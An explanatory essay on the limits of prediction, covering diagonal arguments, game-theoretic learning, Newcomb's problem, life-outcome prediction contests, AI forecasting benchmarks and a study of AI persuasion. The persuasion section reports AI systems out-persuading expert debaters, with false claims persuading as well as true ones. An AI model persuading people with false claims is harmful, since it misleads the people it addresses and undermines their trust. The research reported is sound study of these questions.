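Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a forecast of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. A simple deterministic circuit can do this, but no forecast fed to the box can be correct.

This is a diagonal argument, like Turing's proof about the halting problem. If f(x) is the light that the box flashes after receiving the forecast x, a correct forecast needs f(x) = x, but f(red) = green and f(green) = red. Both possible forecasts are therefore wrong, even if the forecaster knows the position of every particle in the box and has unlimited time and computing power.

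The philosopher Michael Scriven applied the idea to human behaviour in 1965. In one version, the agent works out an unannounced forecast by repeating the forecaster's calculation with the same information, then does the opposite. This works only if the agent can finish the calculation before it has to act. The argument therefore rules out correct forecasts of a contrary agent only if the agent hears them, finds them or works them out in time to respond.

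A forecast can still be perfect if the box never receives it. Someone who sees the box receive the forecast "red" can predict that it will flash green, and will be right every time.

A public forecast can also be correct if the agents respond to it gradually. Suppose a newspaper forecasts a party's share of the vote, and some supporters stay at home when the forecast looks comfortable, so that

actual share = 0.70 − 0.25 × forecast share

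If the newspaper forecasts 60%, the party gets 55%, but if it forecasts 56%, the party gets 56% and the forecast is correct. Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that a correct forecast always exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the result. To find it, the newspaper still has to know how voters react. The box has no correct forecast because its response changes abruptly. If someone gives it a probability of red instead of a colour, it can flash green whenever the probability is 50% or more and red otherwise, which makes every probability wrong.

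Other forecasts make themselves true. If enough depositors believe that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Ismael's example is a machine that has to answer the question "Is the answer you are about to display 'yes'?" Both "yes" and "no" would be correct, so the machine can display either.

Syrakos (2024) argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that we can learn nothing about determinism from the box, and that the puzzle shows only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove their own prediction. This seems right about the box, since bystanders can predict it easily.

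Ismael also argues that no agent inside the universe could have Laplace's data. What happens here one second from now can depend on anything within 300,000 km, and light from the edge of that region takes the whole second to arrive, so no one can collect in advance everything that determines an event. This rules out certain prediction but not reliable prediction, because a burst of radiation from far away could change which light the box flashes but almost never will.

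### Predicting oneself

An agent can't keep a forecast secret from itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a rebellious man called Bob who faces a prediction machine, and notes that Bob could also be the machine. He would then be very good at predicting his own actions but inclined to do the opposite of his final prediction, and he can't always predict correctly while always doing the opposite.

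Most people don't want to defy forecasts of their own choices, but they still have trouble making exact ones before they decide. Someone who has decided to order the soup can confidently predict that they will order it, but this prediction comes from the decision and couldn't have helped them make it. To predict their choice exactly before then, they would have to go through the same deliberation in advance, which takes as long as deciding. A program that tries to simulate itself completely must also simulate the simulation, and so on, so it never finishes.

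Rough forecasts avoid this problem. A person who ordered soup on 45 of their last 50 visits can expect to order it again without simulating anything.

### Devices inside the world they predict

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) turned the diagonal argument into theorems about any device that is part of the universe it predicts. Let u be a complete history of the universe. A device has a setup X(u), such as the program and data in a computer, and a conclusion Y(u), which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The device can infer a quantity if, for each value v the quantity might have, there is a setup x such that Y(u) correctly answers "Is the quantity equal to v?" in every history u where X(u) = x.

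Every device fails on at least one yes-or-no question, such as whether its own conclusion will be "no". A correct conclusion Y would have to satisfy Y = −Y, which is impossible.

Two devices also can't infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. The proof takes three steps:

1. If device 1 can infer device 2's conclusion, it has a setup that guarantees Y₁ = Y₂.
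2. If device 2 can infer device 1's conclusion, it has a setup for the question "Will device 1 conclude 'no'?", which guarantees Y₂ = −Y₁.
3. The two setups are compatible, so some history contains both. In that history Y₁ = Y₂ = −Y₁, which is impossible.

These theorems hold under any laws of physics, for computers more powerful than Turing machines, and even if the device's program already contains the correct answer. They cover observation and memory as well as prediction. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense".

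Wolpert points out that these limits are often irrelevant in practice. An earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, describes a similar result as a proof that no computer in the universe can process information faster than the universe does, but eclipses are still predictable. The theorems are worst-case results about devices that have to be right every time on every question, including questions about their own output. Wolpert notes that for any single quantity there could be a device that infers it. Two devices can also predict each other correctly most of the time if the incompatible setups seldom occur together.

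### Matching pennies

In Wolpert's proof, one device tries to agree with the other, while the other tries to disagree with it. The game of matching pennies has the same conflict. Two players each put down a penny at the same time. Player A wins if both pennies show the same side, and player B wins if they differ.

Suppose both players believe a forecast that B will play heads. A then plays heads too, so B does better by playing tails. If the forecast is tails, B does better by playing heads. Any forecast of a definite move gives one of the players a reason to make it false.

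B can escape by tossing a fair coin. If A plays heads with probability p, A wins with probability

p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½

The result doesn't depend on p, so a superhuman opponent wins half the games, just as a child would. This holds only if the coin is fair and A, unlike the rock-paper-scissors robot, can't see B's move in time to respond. If B plays heads 60% of the time, A can win 60% of the games by always playing heads.

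However, a player who randomises evenly wins only half the games against an opponent who always plays heads, while a more observant player could win every time.

The safe mixture changes if the prizes are unequal. Suppose A values a match on heads at 3, a match on tails at 1 and a mismatch at 0. A is indifferent between heads and tails only if B plays heads with a probability q for which 3q = 1 − q, so B has to play heads one quarter of the time. B's mixture therefore depends on how A values the outcomes. If B doesn't know those values, B has to learn how A behaves by watching A play.

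### Can rational players learn to predict each other?

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game can learn to predict each other's play if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. They called this condition a grain of truth.

Some small sets of strategies satisfy the condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose they play it repeatedly, and each believes the other will either cooperate until some unknown round and then defect, or defect forever once their opponent defects. The best reply to that belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player considers the other's actual strategy possible.

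John Nachbar argued in 1997 that plausible beliefs usually fail the condition in games like matching pennies. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) gives an example. Each player believes the other is tossing a biased coin and tries to estimate the bias. If B has played heads in six rounds out of ten, A might estimate a 58% chance of heads. A rational A then plays heads for certain, because it is the better bet. But B thinks A is tossing a coin, and may forecast only a 50% chance of heads. Neither player is tossing a coin, so both players' initial beliefs ruled out the truth.

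Foster and Young then proved a result that doesn't depend on what the players believe at the start. It applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their moves. Each payoff includes a small random amount drawn before play begins, and each player learns only their own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, may care about the future, and may learn from each other's moves by any method. With probability one, at least one of them never learns to predict the other, in the sense that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero.

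The simplest case is two players who care only about the current round. If both forecast each other well, at least one must be randomising, because if both made definite moves and forecast them correctly, one of them would have a reason to switch. But a rational player randomises only if both moves are worth exactly the same to them.

In Foster and Young's example the prizes are snacks that the loser buys for the winner. Suppose that B expects A to play heads with probability 0.127. B is indifferent only if

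0.127 × U(buy a cone) + 0.873 × U(eat chips) = 0.127 × U(drink a coke) + 0.873 × U(buy a shake)

where U is the value of each result to B. By any given round there have been only finitely many possible histories, so B could have only finitely many forecasts. B's tastes could be any numbers within a range. The chance that they satisfy one of these equations exactly is zero. Players who care about later rounds can use more complicated strategies, and most of the proof deals with them.

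The theorem is about prediction, and a player who can't predict the other's moves won't necessarily do badly. Either player can toss a fair coin every round and lose almost nothing on average. An outside observer may find regularities that the players can't use. In matching pennies, for example, if each player always plays the best reply to the other's past frequencies, the long-run shares of heads and tails approach one half.

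The proof also depends on perfect rationality, which means that a player always chooses the better move, however small the difference in value. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that slightly less rational players, who test their theories of each other and sometimes choose a slightly worse move, can come close to equilibrium most of the time.

### Consistent answers to circular questions

If agent A predicts agent B by simulating it, and B predicts A the same way, neither simulation ends. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed avoiding this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that query the oracle themselves. A program can query the oracle about whether the probability that program T outputs "heads" is greater than p. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below, and may answer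 at random if it is exactly p.

A program might query the oracle about whether it will output heads with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would always output tails, making the answer wrong. Always answering "no" fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs heads half the time, like a careful player of matching pennies. This is consistent because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly one half. A mathematical argument similar to Simon's shows that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

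Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such oracles in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the earlier paper did not fully solve the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it. They supply a proof. Their set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the set itself. In a repeated game with known rules, players who start with suitable beliefs over this set and always choose the best reply eventually play almost as they would in an equilibrium.

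If the players don't know the rules either, they may never learn them, because each may think experimenting is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling for this case. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable it seems, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. The probability that each player's strategy is almost a best reply to the others' then approaches one.

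This is consistent with Foster and Young, who draw payoffs from a continuous range, where almost all numbers are uncomputable. Wyeth and colleagues assume computable payoffs, and there are few enough of those for a player to give each a nonzero probability in advance.

No program can answer as a reflective oracle does, but Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approach one such oracle by repeatedly revising its answers. No one can tell at any point how close the answers are. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* calls its solution "purely theoretical", and the newer solution by Wyeth and colleagues is too.

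A deeper problem is that all the players have to consult the same oracle. Suppose two drivers each want to keep to the same side of the road as the other. "Both will keep left" and "both will keep right" are equally consistent, and a shared oracle picks one for them. Real drivers need a law or a custom to settle which side to use. Wyeth and colleagues themselves say that equilibrium arises naturally only to the extent that giving the players a common oracle is natural.

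### Partners who see different things

Agents with the same goal can still be hard to coordinate, even though they don't try to defeat each other's forecasts. In a version of the tiger problem, two people face the two doors. They listen separately, can't talk, and have to open the same door at the same moment. If one of them hears two growls from the left, that person is 97% sure the tiger is there, but only 70% sure that the other's two growls also both came from the left. Each person has to plan for what the other may have heard, and for how the other plans for the same uncertainty.

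Computer scientists call this model a decentralised POMDP. A single agent can choose its actions using only its belief about the tiger, but two partners can't predict each other's actions from that belief alone. With three actions and two possible growls, each partner has about 14 million possible four-step plans, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs of plans.

Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that deciding whether a good enough joint plan exists for a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. The problem is therefore as hard as any whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time method can solve every case, and unlike the corresponding result for a single agent, this doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Some cases may still be easier. If the partners can share everything they observe instantly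 and without penalty, their problem becomes an ordinary single-agent POMDP.

Hans Witsenhausen found in 1968 that giving two controllers different information can change even a very simple control problem. A number x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller sees x exactly and may shift it by any amount u. The second has to guess the shifted number from a reading with added noise of standard deviation 1. Their total penalty is 0.04u² plus the squared error of the guess.

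When a single controller with a perfect memory faces a linear system, bell-curve noise and squared penalties, the best rule is always linear, meaning that each action is a fixed multiple of the controller's estimate. In this problem, the best linear rules give an average penalty of 0.96. The pair does much better if the controller that sees x shifts it to 5 when it is positive and to −5 when it is negative. These values are so far apart that the partner can almost always distinguish them through the noise, so the shift serves as a signal as well as a correction, and the average penalty falls to 0.40. Engineers have since found more elaborate rules with a penalty of about 0.17, but nobody has proved which rule is best. A single controller that remembered x would leave it alone, report it correctly and incur no penalty.

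### When a choice is evidence

Partners can sometimes coordinate without a signal because they think alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions with the same model they use for everything else. Unlike Hutter's AIXI, which treats itself as separate from its environment, these agents consider whole universes that include themselves, so their own actions are evidence about what similar agents will do.

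Their example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability q, it expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff if q is above 5/7, about 71%, and q is well above that for an exact copy in the same situation.

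Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with a Solomonoff-style preference for simple hypotheses starts out expecting other agents to be somewhat similar to itself, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. They also show that if such agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents eventually act almost optimally according to those beliefs, including their beliefs about how similar they are to each other. Meulemans and colleagues, too, use reflective oracles to ensure the grain of truth.

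The calculation follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected outcome, given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects. One copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so a causal reasoner defects.

### How good must Newcomb's predictor be?

The best-known case of this disagreement is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. A closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise.

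Suppose the predictor is right with probability q, whichever choice you make. By evidential reasoning, the closed box alone is worth 1,000,000q, and both boxes are worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q). The closed box alone is better if

q > 1,001,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.5005

The two choices therefore have equal expected value when the predictor is right 50.05% of the time. At 60% accuracy, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both. The argument only requires the predictor to be a fairly good judge of character, not a godlike intelligence.

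Evidential reasoning favors taking one box only if the million is more likely for people who take one box than for people who take both, by at least 0.1 percentage points. A predictor can have a high overall success rate without meeting this condition. If 90% of people take one box, a predictor that always expects one box is right 90% of the time, but it puts the million in everybody's box, so people who take both do better. The difference must also remain after you account for what you know about yourself. If the predictor goes only by age, and you know your age, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box.

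Some arguments depend on a perfect predictor. One is that nobody can leave with $1,001,000, so the real choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,000. But if the predictor is 99% accurate, some people who take both boxes leave with $1,001,000. Another is that the prediction leaves you no free choice, which is far less plausible when the predictor is right only 60% of the time.

A perfect predictor also has to keep its forecast secret. If both boxes were transparent, a contrary person could take both when they saw the million and only the empty box when they didn't, making every prediction wrong. If someone decides by a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee, it can be right only 50% of the time. Nozick dealt with this by having the predictor leave the closed box empty for anyone it expects to randomise.

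Causal decision theorists reject this calculation however accurate the predictor is. Let m be the probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000m. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever m is, and your choice can't change m. Causal decision theorists accept that people who take one box usually leave richer, but they attribute this to the predictor rewarding the kind of person who takes one box.

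Before the prediction is made, a causal reasoner who can commit to taking one box should do so if the predictor responds to the commitment and is right more than 50.05% of the time, because committing makes the million more likely to be there. Once the prediction has been made, a longer record of correct predictions will not persuade a causal reasoner to take only one box, because the argument for taking both does not depend on the predictor being unreliable.

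## How predictable people and events have proved

The predictor in Newcomb's problem needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. Over the past ten years, researchers have run large contests to test how well anyone can predict real lives and public events.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families study follows thousands of children born in large American cities around the year 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents, teachers and later the children, and tested the children at home. In 2017 a group led from Princeton University ran a prediction contest using the study's data, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

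Contestants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9. They had to predict six things about the family when the child was 15:

- the child's grade point average (GPA);
- the child's grit, or perseverance;
- whether the family had been evicted;
- how much material hardship it had suffered;
- whether the child's main carer had been laid off;
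- whether the carer had taken part in job training.

The contestants saw these results for half of the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose results they had kept back. The score was

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) ÷ (squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and predicting the average for every family scores 0. Of the 160 teams, the best scored about 0.2 for GPA and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The typical error is about 11% smaller at a score of 0.2 than when predicting the average, and 2.5% smaller at 0.05.

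The organisers compared these scores with those of a simple formula that used only four variables: the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or a similar measure, at age 9. The best entries did only slightly better than this formula, and many did worse.

Most outcomes in the survey have proved hard to predict, not only the six the organisers chose. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the carer was married to the child's other parent (R² of 0.63), the child's height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

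For the median outcome, the complicated modelling improved R² by only 0.01 over a formula with a single variable. The improvement was large for height, but it had a simple explanation. The best single variable, the child's sex, gave an R² of 0.33. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, this rose to 0.62, the same as for the best of the complicated models.

### Why the predictions missed

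Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose GPA was far from what the winning model had predicted. They divide the average squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

Here Y is a child's GPA, X is everything the survey recorded about the child by age 9, f(X) is the prediction, and m(X) is the true average GPA of all children with exactly that record.

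The first part, called irreducible error, arises because children with identical records go on to get different grades. No algorithm can reduce it without further information. The second part, called learning error, arises because the algorithm incorrectly estimates the average grade for children with a given record. More examples or a better method can reduce it.

A boy given the pseudonym Charles had a predicted GPA of 3.15 and an actual GPA of 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term the survey asked about he was working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother then put a stop to this and his grades recovered, but nobody could have recorded any of these events when he was 9.

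In other cases the information existed but the survey missed it. At age 9, a girl called Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four possible answers, for a relationship that included physical fights and being thrown out of the house. Her predicted GPA was 2.71, but her actual GPA was 1.25. Another girl, Lola, did much better than predicted, perhaps because her grandparents and an elderly neighbour looked after her.

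Learning error is hard to avoid with so many variables. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, and the contestants had 2,121 families to learn from. Data on more families would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce the irreducible error, but it could increase the learning error because the algorithm would have to learn about more variables from the same number of families.

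The interviews can't show how much of the error was of each kind. It is also easy to find a reason for bad grades once you know about them, although the team tried to limit this by not telling the main interviewer the child's GPA. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

### Predicting births from national registers

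*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict, from data up to the end of 2020, which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Most worked with a survey that had usable results for 1,382 people. A smaller group also worked with the national registers, which cover the income, jobs, housing and families of about six million people in this age group.

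The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of people who had a child that the model identified):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model based on the registers scored 0.59. It identified 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of those it predicted would have a child did. The best survey model scored 0.76. It identified 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of those it predicted would have a child did.

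Two teams using register data used the kind of neural network that underlies language models. One adapted life2vec, which treats a life as a sequence of events, and the other trained a large language model on life histories written in ordinary language. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the winner, which used a more conventional method that combines many decision trees.

A simple formula based on age, sex, education and family situation scored only 0.19 on the register data. Part of the winner's advantage over it may come from the choice of cut-off, because the formula predicted a birth only when the probability was above 50%, while several teams chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1.

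The survey model did well mainly because the survey had asked people whether they wanted a child, and when. A formula using only the answers to those questions scored 0.64. The survey and register scores aren't directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey group. But the register model also did worse when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people.

### Is the limit in the world or in the data?

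Very different methods can all get about the same score even when the remaining errors are not due to chance. Contestants would be right about half the time whether they were predicting a fair coin or a pseudorandom generator, but they would need only the seed to predict the generator perfectly.

To find out what limits a prediction, researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether the score changes. Sivak and colleagues first varied the number of people used to train the register model. Beyond about 100,000, adding more people made almost no difference, so the model was not limited by a lack of examples.

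They then combined the best models in several ways, but this didn't improve the predictions. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. This suggests that the choice of method wasn't the main problem, although the same result would occur if all five methods shared a weakness.

At least part of the limit on prediction came from the data. The survey models got much worse without the question about wanting children. When Sivak and colleagues gave the best survey model the register model's predictions as an extra variable, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people with both survey and register data.

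Finally, they estimated how much is due to chance. They simulated a population in which everyone knows whether they want a child in the next three years and acts accordingly. The only uncertainties are how long it takes to conceive, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. A model given all other information about these simulated people scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a population like the survey's, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

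The best model of real survey data scored 0.76, so chance in reproduction explains only part of its error. The rest comes from missing information, imperfect methods, or chance in other parts of life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. The true ceiling could be higher than estimated, because medical tests might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance. But Sivak and colleagues think it is probably lower, because real people also change their minds and break up, which the simulation ignores.

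### Forecasting public events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting political and economic forecasts from 284 experts. He reported in 2005 that the experts on average hardly did better than simple rules such as "no change", and he later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Some slow changes were more predictable. Tetlock had collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. In these, specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

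In tournaments that began in 2011, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues identified a small group of unusually accurate amateurs, whom they called superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

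AI systems have caught up with these people only recently. The forecasting platform Metaculus has held regular contests between its professional forecasters and AI systems. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The AI systems were behind by 11, 9, 18 and 20 points, and only the 9-point gap could plausibly be due to chance. Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead in February, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

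In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuing test of forecasting. Half of the score comes from questions generated from data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from questions on prediction markets, where people bet on events. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several language models to search for news, break a question into parts and produce a forecast.

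The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, meaning that if the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The test found no clear difference in accuracy, but this doesn't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

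The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also says that the adjustment gets less reliable with time. The institute planned to question superforecasters again in autumn 2026.

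Another problem is that entrants see the current market price before they answer the market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that 442 entrants had done worse by 11 August than they would have by copying the price. No entrant had reliably done better, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If two forecasters both stay close to the price and tie, the tie is little evidence of which would do better without it.

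On 5 September 2026 an AI system won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, competing against hundreds of people and other AI systems. Two other AI systems came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The human entrants were competing for shares of only $5,000, while the companies had reputations to build. Still, three places in the top five are better evidence of skill than the win alone, because anyone who finishes first among hundreds has probably had some luck.

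Luck is also hard to rule out in the stories about money. One developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. With fair bets, the chance of multiplying a stake that much would be at most 1 in 55,000. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, so a few people could win that much without skill.

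The best AI systems are now probably about as good as the best people at this kind of question, which is sooner than many expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a podcast in which the forecaster Nate Silver thought this would take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen thought one or two.

### Do the gains extend to long-range questions?

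Nobody knows yet how AI systems compare with superforecasters over longer periods. The questions in the September cup all had answers by the end of the season. On ForecastBench, a system gets a preliminary rank about 10 days after it enters and a full rank after 50 days. The benchmark also contains questions with longer horizons, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so no comparison with them can yet cover much more than two years.

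AI systems will answer longer-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked one whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, the system put the chance at 7%. This seems reasonable, but nobody can score it for another 14 years, and even then a single 7% forecast would be little evidence of how well the system predicts.

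One could instead test AI on old long-range questions whose answers are known. But the answers may be in the model's training data or turn up in its searches. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to doubt several claims that AI beats superforecasters.

AI's results may also not carry over to conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind superforecasters on them in 2026. Answers to conditional questions matter more to someone choosing a policy than forecasts of what will happen anyway.

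### Changing people's minds

A persuader only needs to know what to say next, not how someone's life will turn out. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled people in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, in which a person or an AI system tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

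The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a later experiment, 43 of them returned after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did.

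| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement over the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The top tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p over the control group, and AI increased it by 21p. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could be from about 1.5p to 12p, but AI's lead of roughly 15p is clear.

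AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

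When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

The participants were also paid to read long messages from a stranger, and few voters would spend 14 minutes doing that. A friend or a canvasser at the door might do better against AI than the people in these experiments did.

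### Are trained people already near the limit?

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting or persuasion. Both had found prediction difficult in their own research, Narayanan as a co-author of the Fragile Families results and Kapoor as a co-author of the Dutch ones. They reasoned that much of the error in these tasks is due to chance and that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance. In chess, by contrast, people were far from the best possible play, so computers had much more room to overtake them.

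Their prediction was fairly specific. On forecasting, it was about geopolitical events such as elections, and it compared performance with that of trained people, especially teams with simple software. On persuasion, it was about getting people to act against their own interests.

The forecasting results so far are consistent with this, because the best AI systems have roughly matched superforecasters without clearly passing them. But matching them doesn't show that anyone is near a limit. AI systems were well behind in mid-2025 and still improving quickly a year later. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, this improvement should slow down soon, at about the level of the best human teams. AI scores well above that level would show that people were not near the limit.

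Their reasoning looks wrong for persuasion by text. Writing speed limited how far the debaters moved participants' opinions, and the faster AI moved them further. The narrower prediction, about acting against one's own interests, remains untested. Participants lose nothing by agreeing with a policy and very little by giving away part of an unexpected £1. A proper test would have to involve persuading people to give up something that mattered to them, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve it.

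## Claims about what advanced AI could do

Arguments about advanced AI often involve abilities far beyond winning a forecasting contest or raising money for charity. Some of these abilities would need almost unlimited information or computation. Others need only an AI that is faster than its rivals, or somewhat better. Four questions help to tell which is which:

1. How much must the agent observe?
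2. How much must it compute?
3. How fast do errors grow along its plan?
4. Can it correct the plan as it goes?

The last two questions need to be considered together. Errors that double every minute hardly matter to an agent that corrects itself every second, and an agent that can't correct anything may still succeed if errors grow slowly, as they do in eclipse forecasts. A claim is doubtful if it requires observations or computation that nobody could carry out, or if errors grow fast and the agent can't correct them.

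### Physics from three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Alien Message*, imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars start to flicker, one each second, and over about seven weeks the flickers encode a picture of four million bits. Another picture arrives every ten years. People study the pictures in between, work out that they show objects in a five-dimensional space, and can soon predict the next one. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

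He accepts a limit on what anyone can learn from a picture. On average, each bit received can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But this limit is very high, since three small webcam frames contain about 22 million bits and the basic equations of physics fit on a page.

The bits help only if they are relevant to the law being deduced, and most of the bits in a picture of an apple aren't. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, titotal (2023) gives a physicist's reply. Under Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side show no visible attraction. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction moves each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds, roughly a millionth of the width of a webcam pixel. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently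 because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze exerts several billion times as much force on an apple.

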